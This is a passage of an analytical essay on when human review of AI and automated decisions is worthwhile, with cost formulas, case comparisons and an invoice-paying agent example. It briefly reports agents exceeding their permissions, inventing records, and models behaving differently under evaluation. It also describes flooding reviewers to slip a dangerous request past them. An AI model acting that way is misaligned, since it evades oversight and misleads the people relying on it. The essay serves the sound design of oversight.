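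Careful review therefore allows some saving, but not most of what a supplier might promise. Software could increase that saving by searching for likely omissions, such as every mention of a weapon, although it would miss those nobody thought to search for.

A police force could also review a sample. Suppose it has 1,000 summaries, gives 100 of them the full 70 minutes, and checks only the links in the rest. This takes about 267 hours instead of 1,500, a saving of 82 percent. If four of the 100 have a serious omission, about 36 of the other 900 probably do too. The force could compare this estimated error rate with the rate for officers' own summaries to judge whether the system is good enough to use. But sampling would not help the people in those 36 cases, so it would not satisfy a law that promises every person a meaningful review.

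An experiment with university staff illustrates the pressure on reviewers. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. The study explored the experts' experience of the work, so it does not show that checking selectively catches more errors.

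The grading system used a general-purpose model, but a university could still measure its accuracy by comparing its marks with those of experienced examiners. Relins and Birks say that any system built on such a model inherits its problems, however narrow the task. This claim seems too broad when the output is a number and the examiners have a marking scheme. It is more convincing when the output is a summary, because experts may disagree about what a summary should include.

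A task's importance can also change after the AI has done it. A routine incident summary becomes critical when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is in danger. The summary would not get careful review under a rule that requires it only for "high-stakes" uses, unless the supervisor went back to the original report.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" in a 2016 conference paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where the operators made serious mistakes but also had misleading instruments.

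Green describes how Austria's employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support to offer job seekers. The service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the result a "second opinion" that staff would review. By making both claims, an agency can take credit when the software is right and blame a caseworker when it is wrong.

Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. The chief called the work "sloppy" and said that facial recognition had not failed, despite having also said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, because they chose to use a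 system with known weaknesses on Black faces in a mostly Black city.

However, a more careful investigation could have prevented the arrest, as Green accepts. The detective could have looked for other evidence, so this is a less clear case of a crumple zone than that of an overseer who has 15 seconds and no other evidence. The chief could also have forbidden arrests based on a match alone, and the department agreed to such a ban in a 2024 legal settlement. Unlike disciplining one detective, the ban protects people even when the officer on duty is careless.

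Article 14 could reduce this problem or make it worse. The deployer has to give overseers real authority, which should stop it from appointing people who can only watch. But the article also provides an identifiable person to blame. An employer who gives a recruiter 500 evaluations to check in a day should be held responsible for the errors that get through, even if the recruiter approved each one.

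### Reasons other than accuracy

A person who could lose their liberty or their child may be owed a human decision even if software would be right slightly more often. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) lists dignity, legitimacy and accountability among the values human oversight can promote, but also notes that people tend to oversee poorly. In 2020 the computer scientist Reuben Binns argued that individual justice requires human judgment, because a decision-maker should consider a person's own circumstances and not only the pattern of similar cases.

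A human decision-maker can explain a decision. A caseworker, for example, can tell a claimant which rule they failed to meet and answer questions about it. The explanation is valuable only if the caseworker knows the reason for the decision. A caseworker who refused the claim because the score was low can do little more than repeat the score. A language model can write a fluent explanation, but Relins and Birks cite research showing that such explanations often leave out what determined the answer.

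A person can also hear an appeal. Suppose software stops someone's benefits because they missed an appointment, and the form has no place to say they were in the hospital. An official who reads a letter from the hospital has independent evidence and a specific question to answer. That is much easier than watching thousands of decisions for an unknown error. When the GDPR allows a solely automated decision under a contract or with a person's consent, it generally gives the person the right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

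Appeals leave many errors uncorrected, because people have to know they can appeal and have the time and confidence to do so. If software wrongly refuses 500 claims and a fifth of the claimants appeal, 400 errors remain even if every appeal succeeds. Green also objects that the correction may come too late, for example after a family has lost its home.

A third reason to require a human overseer is that people may want someone who can be questioned and removed from office to be responsible for a decision. This does not always require a person to approve each case. A minister can answer for the choice of an automated benefits system, and may deserve more blame for its failures than the clerk who approved its output.

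The law professor Aziz Huq argued in 2020 against a general right to a human decision, and suggested that people might instead have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. This is persuasive where accuracy matters most. If doctors misread 30 more scans per 1,000 than software did, few patients would accept the extra errors to have a human decide. The hospital could let the software read the scan and have a doctor explain the result and listen to objections. A criminal sentence is different because it depends partly on what the offender deserves, which no measure of accuracy can settle.

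## Deciding where to place human oversight

When the main reason for having a person review an AI system's decisions is accuracy, someone has to work out whether the review will improve it. That depends on the conditions the reviewer works under, which differ greatly among the nine cases.

### Nine cases compared

| Case | Time available | Number of decisions | Independent evidence | Reviewer's competence | Authority | Can anyone undo the harm? |
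|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor faults | Seconds to hours | Very few | Several instruments, some misleading | High for practiced faults | Wide, but not to cancel a correct safety action | Not once fuel melts |
| Nuclear launch orders | 12 minutes or less | None yet under attack | Little that the president can see directly | Nobody has experience | Complete | No |
| False missile warnings | Minutes | A few alarms among thousands of routine conferences | Direct sensor data, though less for Petrov | High, with constant practice | Could reject the warning | An alert yes, a launch no |
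| Collision avoidance | About 35 seconds (TCAS), under a second (Auto GCAS) | Very few per pilot | Almost no time to use any | High, if conscious | May refuse or override | No, but a needless climb does little harm |
| Pilots as backup | About 90 seconds to several minutes | Very few | Working instruments among faulty ones | High, but little practice at this task | Full, though software opposed it on the 737 MAX | Only early on |
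| Military AI | Minutes to years | Up to about 1,000 a day | Available, but often unread | Trained staff, in short supply | Could refuse or postpone | Not after a strike |
| Coding agents | Usually no deadline | Up to hundreds a day | Often missing from the prompt | Good, but attention fades | Could refuse anything | Usually |
| AI research | Days to months | Growing quickly | Proof checkers or known results, where they exist | Often below what the work requires | Could reject the work | Usually, until someone relies on it |
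| Legally required overseers | Often seconds per case | Up to hundreds a day | Case files, the person's own account | Varies widely | Full on paper | Sometimes, on appeal |

Authority varies least in this table. Nearly every reviewer could say no, but some stopped the error and others approved it. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, likewise warns that armed forces can misidentify targets even where a human remains formally in control. A rule that only gives reviewers authority would therefore have helped few of the reviewers in the table.

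Extra time helps a reviewer most when time is very short. With half a minute, a person can follow a simple order but can't investigate. Beyond a few minutes, more time helps only if the reviewer has something to check. Officers rejected a false report of a missile attack within six minutes because they could see the sensor data. The American military didn't correct its record of the school in Minab, even though it had years to do so.

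Short deadlines usually favor automation, but nuclear launch orders are an exception because a mistaken launch would be a catastrophe, unlike an unnecessary shutdown or aircraft climb.

Oversight can suffer when people have too few decisions to make or too many. Pilots rarely face a failed airspeed sensor, so they get little practice, while programmers see so many requests that they stop reading them. The missile warning officers were in an unusually good position because their routine work often included odd readings, and alarms were rare enough to take seriously.

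Accidents and near misses attract investigators, so these cases are not a fair sample. They show what reviewers lacked when oversight failed, but not how often each arrangement fails.

### When review pays

Reviewing every action pays when

p·c·L > (1 − p)·w·K + t

Here p is the share of actions that are wrong, c is the reviewer's catch rate, and L is the loss from an uncaught error. The left side is the average loss that review prevents per action. On the right, w is the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks, K is the loss from each wrong override, and t is the loss from the review itself, including delay.

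Delay can make up most of t. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes a report by Anthropic that its Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, an error costs $1,000 and a review costs $0.50. Suppose also that reviewers catch 14 percent of errors, about the same share as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment. Ignoring wrong overrides, review prevents 0.001 × 0.14 × $1,000 = $0.14 of loss per action, less than a third of its cost. To break even, reviewers would have to catch 50 percent of errors. A manager who assumed they catch every error would estimate the benefit at $1.00 per action and approve the review.

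Now suppose half the errors occur in 2 percent of the actions, such as those that send money to a new account. In that group, one action in 40 is wrong, and reviewing an action prevents an average loss of $3.50, seven times the cost of the review.

| Actions reviewed, out of 100,000 | Errors among them | Errors caught | Loss prevented | Cost of review | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 100 | 14 | $14,000 | $50,000 | −$36,000 |
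| The riskiest 2,000 | 50 | 7 | $7,000 | $1,000 | +$6,000 |
| The other 98,000 | 50 | 7 | $7,000 | $49,000 | −$42,000 |

If reviewers also blocked 1 percent of the correct actions in the risky group, at a cost of $20 each, the company would still gain about $5,600, down from $6,000. But it has to be able to identify the risky group beforehand. If it reviewed 2,000 actions picked at random, it would lose an average of $0.36 on each, the same as when people review everything.

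Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that reads bank statements and invoices: review is worthwhile if its cost, plus the expected loss from errors that remain afterwards, is less than the expected loss from accepting the software's answer. No single confidence threshold is therefore right for a whole document. A company might accept a supplier's street name at 95 percent confidence but have a person check a bank account number read with the same confidence.

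AI reviewers can follow a rule like this when they know the numbers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI model drafts to check, counting each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when the chance of an error was above 4.5 percent. The model almost always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near that threshold. However, the experimenters told the model the error rate, which a company seldom knows.

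### What the formula leaves out

A record without errors proves less than it seems to. If n independent trials produce none, the highest error rate that remains plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

By this formula, showing that the error rate is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without an error. Lonkar adds that invoices from one supplier's template shouldn't count as independent trials, because software that reads one correctly will probably read them all correctly.

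Anthropic commissioned a test in which the company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude agents running in auto mode, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, success rates above about 0.4 percent would be implausible. But the test used 72 scenarios, each run ten times, and if the repeats added no information, a rate of 4 percent would still be plausible.

Average losses also obscure the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose each action has a one-in-a-billion chance of an error that costs $50 million and bankrupts the company. The expected loss is $0.05 per action, so a $0.50 review fails the test even if it catches every such error. But a company that takes ten million actions a year has about a 1 percent chance of bankruptcy each year, and its owners may be willing to pay a lot to reduce that. For a nuclear launch, nobody can put a sensible dollar value on L.

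Errors can also spread when later actions build on earlier ones that nobody checked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a formula for this, where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, r is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread:

cost per action = r(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

The cheapest policy is to review either every action or none if errors don't spread, but it may be best to review only some if they do. In the book's examples, a company should leave 78 percent of actions unreviewed when the harm is about a third of the review cost, but only 8 percent when it is four-fifths. The formula behind these figures assumes that reviewed actions do no harm, so following it leads to too much review when reviewers miss most errors.

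The catch rate also falls as reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that a system with a tiring reviewer is safest when it sends only some of its risky actions for review, because beyond a certain point each extra request weakens the reviewer's attention to the others. Attackers can exploit this by flooding a reviewer with harmless requests before a dangerous one.

A company may also count only its own losses. If customers bear $900 of each $1,000 error, the company will count only $100 of the benefit of preventing it. The formula doesn't account for rights either. A benefits agency may owe a claimant a hearing even when the hearing costs more than the errors it prevents.

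### A sequence of questions

An organization can work through these questions for each kind of action, because one system may need different safeguards for different actions.

1. Which error should the reviewer catch, and how much harm would it do?
2. How long is it from the first sign of the error until the harm is permanent, and would a slow reviewer still finish in time?
3. What evidence will the reviewer have that does not come through the AI system?
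4. Could an ordinary member of staff recognize the error from that evidence?
5. How many decisions will each reviewer face in a shift, and how many of them will be wrong?
6. Can the reviewer stop or reverse the action, and will managers accept the delay?
7. Does review pass the cost test, or is there another reason to pay for it, such as a legal right or a possible catastrophe?
8. When someone plants errors in the reviewers' normal work, how many do they catch, and how many correct actions do they block?

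Several of these questions match conditions in Gaube and colleagues' framework. When they applied it to hiring, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other, so another useful question is which person is responsible.

The planted errors are necessary because reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to their performance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) presents an interface that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident but were no more accurate.

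*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes two ways to test how well human reviewers catch errors. An organization can insert invented failures into the approval queue, or it can replay past cases. For past cases, experts first take their time to establish the right answers, and the organization then measures how many errors reviewers catch under their usual workload.

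The test has to include correct actions as well as enough planted errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere between about 58 and 92 percent. Catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to about 71–87 percent. Spreading the planted errors over weeks is better because it keeps them rare.

### When a person cannot do the job

When there are too many decisions or too little time for human review, limits set in advance are usually the best substitute. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too quickly for anyone to supervise, so engineers define its limits beforehand. Similarly, Anthropic's classifier should never approve sending code or passwords to outsiders. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

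An automatic stop works where stopping is safe. Software can halt an agent that starts deleting files at ten times its usual rate, and a person can then investigate without a deadline.

Adding a delay before an action becomes final turns a fast decision into a slow one. For example, an agent can move deleted files to a folder that software empties after 30 days, which also makes the deletion reversible. The delay and the reversibility help only if someone looks for mistakes during that time.

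Audits find errors after they occur. Manheim and Homewood suggest measuring any form of supervision by multiplying its rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If an audit covers 20 percent of errors, detects 80 percent of those and leads to the repair of half of those detected, it corrects only 8 percent of all errors. It may still be valuable if it reveals a fault that engineers can remove.

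Using a better system can sometimes cost less than adding a reviewer. *Counting the Bandages* compared a stronger AI model working alone with a small model whose drafts another model reviewed. Neither arrangement let an error through, but the one with review cost 2.2 times as much and took about three times as long.

If none of these would reduce the risk enough, the organization should not deploy the system for that task. Manheim and Homewood stress that meaningful supervision is not always possible.

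### An AI agent that pays invoices

Suppose an AI agent compares a company's 10,000 monthly invoices with purchase orders and pays them. In a typical month, it would pay about 20 twice or in the wrong amount, losing an average of $500 on each. It would also pay one fraudulent invoice, in which a criminal has replaced a real supplier's bank details, at a loss of $20,000. These figures are invented, but a company could estimate its own from past payments.

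If a clerk who costs $40 an hour spent one minute on every invoice, the review would cost about $6,700 a month. At a catch rate of 14 percent, it would save $4,200. The clerk would spend most of the time on invoices that software can check more reliably against the purchase order and past payments.

Catching the fraud requires a different check. About 300 invoices a month contain new or changed bank details, and the fraudulent one is among them. Comparing the agent's output with a picture of the invoice would catch a misread number but not the fraud, because the criminal wrote the invoice. Instead, the clerk should phone the supplier on a number the company already had. The call provides independent evidence, takes about 15 minutes and costs $10.

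If the calls catch 90 percent of frauds, they prevent $60 of loss per call. If the clerk also delays 5 percent of honest payments because nobody answers, at a cost of $30 each, that adds about $1.50 to the cost of each call. The calls still easily pass the cost test.

The supplier's details must also come from a record that the agent can't edit. Reid and colleagues describe an AI agent that invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. An agent that could add a bank account to the supplier database might later treat its own entry as confirmation.

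The company could combine the calls with other safeguards. The agent would send payments in one batch at the end of the day, so staff could cancel them until then. A manager would approve payments above $50,000, perhaps 20 a month. Software would stop the whole batch if its total exceeded twice the normal amount, and a daily cap would keep one day's losses from bankrupting the company. Each month an auditor would check 100 randomly chosen invoices for errors that nobody had anticipated.

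To test the clerk, the company could plant ten false changes of bank details a month, using accounts it controls. Some should include a phone number on the invoice, since in a real fraud a hurried clerk might call that number and reach the criminal. If the clerk caught 27 of 30 in three months, the true catch rate could be as low as 74 percent. That would still be good enough, because the calls save more money than they cost at any catch rate above about 17 percent.

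### A person for every high-stakes decision

The most popular position is that a person should approve every high-stakes decision. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants Congress to require a human in the loop for any decision that involves lethal force or escalation. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to attack. Mitchell and colleagues add that most companies can't afford to test an agent thoroughly, so someone has to judge its actions as they happen.

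This position is strongest for decisions that are few, slow and permanent. A legal minimum would also prevent a hurried commander from removing people altogether, but it guarantees only that someone is there. The Center tries to fix this by requiring AI systems to explain their recommendations in a form people can read. That would help an officer notice a bad argument, but not a false premise in a readable report, such as the one about the Chinese ship's cargo.

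In *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Santoro (2026) argues that human oversight can work as a backstop in traffic management, where errors are visible and delay is tolerable. In combat, Santoro argues, people have little time and poor information, and their mistakes are permanent, so last-minute human intervention is least reliable where the stakes are highest.

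Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to a van of that color. They look at how it moves and how close it is to known dangers. Santoro argues that if those clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition while tired and afraid. Santoro answers the objection that each battle is new by saying that a situation too strange for a model with extensive data will probably also be too strange for one person under pressure.

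The essay's best point concerns the balance between errors. Soldiers may attack civilians or let a real threat pass, and reducing one risk tends to raise the other. If q is the probability that the van is a threat, H the harm of attacking civilians and M the harm of missing a threat, an attack does less expected harm than holding fire only when

q > H / (H + M)

If a government considers killing civilians nine times as bad as missing a threat, soldiers should hold fire unless they are more than 90 percent sure the target is a threat. Santoro is right that governments should settle this in advance, through military doctrine and law, instead of leaving it to whoever is on duty.

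Somebody still has to estimate q, and a person may have evidence that the model lacks. A soldier might see a child in the van, or hear on the radio that an aid group is in the area. Santoro objects to relying on an operator who has almost no time and no more information than the system. That objection doesn't apply to the officers who rejected the American missile alarms, because they had separate data.

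High-stakes decisions also don't always have short deadlines. Reviewers may have weeks to assess a strike on a building that has stood for decades. Oversight weakens when reviewers are rushed, lack evidence or face too many decisions. These conditions often accompany high stakes in combat, but high stakes alone don't create them.

*Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) also argues that approving a specific strike comes too late, because algorithms may already have made significant decisions by then. This is a good reason to involve people earlier, but a weaker reason to remove the final check, since officials who looked at the evidence late did stop the operation against the ship.

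Santoro would have operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing instead of second-guessing individual attacks. Such monitoring is useful but slow. Suppose a fault doubles the share of wrong strikes from 2 to 4 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a monitor would need the results of about 390 strikes. By then about 16 would have hit the wrong people. Where there is time, the military should check each target as well as monitor the system.

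### Relying on automatic checks

Some developers have largely replaced human approval of each action with automatic checks, and in coding the evidence favors the automatic checks. They can also catch what a busy person would miss. At Anthropic, an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing records requested full administrative control instead, and an automatic classifier blocked the request.

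Staff at a leading AI company can't review everything its agents do. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which staff read about 50. Which records staff read therefore matters more than how carefully they read them, and that selection depends on AI systems that may share the flaws of the agents they monitor. Reading a random sample of unflagged records would help show what the monitors miss.

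A good automatic checker can also leave human reviewers less able to catch errors themselves. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization that decides how much to spend on keeping its reviewers in practice. In the paper's example, the best checker detects 99.3 percent of errors while it works, and the weakest detects 86.8 percent. But the organization with the best checker stops giving its reviewers routine practice. When the checker fails, they at first detect 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75 percent for reviewers who stayed in practice because their organization had the weakest checker.

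These results come from a model, but there is some evidence from medicine. In one study, after doctors began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies, they found growths in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4 percent before. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed.

An organization with a very good checker should still usually keep it, because it prevents more errors overall unless it fails often. The organization can reserve some decisions for people, as Reid and colleagues recommend, and plan for outages. In Gan and Gan's illustration, if staff accept false alarms on 20 percent of correct work during an outage instead of 5 percent, they detect 50.6 percent of errors instead of 21.5 percent. Suspending the work until the checker is working again may be better.

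### Where the comparisons fail

Engineers know most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft can fail, and the equipment changes slowly, so a crew can practice for a fault this year and expect the same alarms next year. AI models are general-purpose, and companies replace them within months. Epoch AI, for example, tested Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double about every four months, so a reviewer who has learned one model's typical mistakes may soon have to check a newer model whose mistakes are fewer but less familiar.

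This also limits how long a test with planted errors stays valid. The invoice clerk's results should stay valid, because the fraud comes from criminals and the phone call doesn't depend on the model. A test of whether people catch the agent's own misreadings would need repeating with each new version.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI models are increasingly able to recognize an evaluation and change their behavior. A relief valve, by contrast, has no way to distinguish a drill from an accident. The error rate a company measures for a model before deployment may therefore be lower than the rate in actual use, even if the test was large.

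Nuclear power and aviation also have specific rules for keeping operators in practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months and take an operating test every year. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. The EU AI Act requires competent overseers but does not specify how they should stay competent when AI does the routine work.

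Airlines also learn from published investigations of how other crews lost control. Reid and colleagues find that data on AI agents' failures are scarce, because companies worry about their reputations and public databases mostly record dramatic cases. A company usually can't find out, for example, how often another company's invoice agent paid the wrong supplier.

A regulator also cannot assess a general agent as it would a reactor, by working from a full list of what the system will do. Reid and colleagues suggest treating the agent more like an apprentice, who earns more freedom by doing well, but they note that nobody can hold an AI system accountable as they could a person. The system's record may also be of little use in predicting how the model that replaces it will behave.

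AI agents are easier to test than airline crews in one respect, because a company can run an agent through thousands of simulated invoices overnight. The company can also limit the agent's possible actions until they can all be listed. An agent that can only pay approved suppliers, up to the amount of a purchase order, is closer to the reactor case than one with free access to the company's bank account, but it will do less of the company's work.
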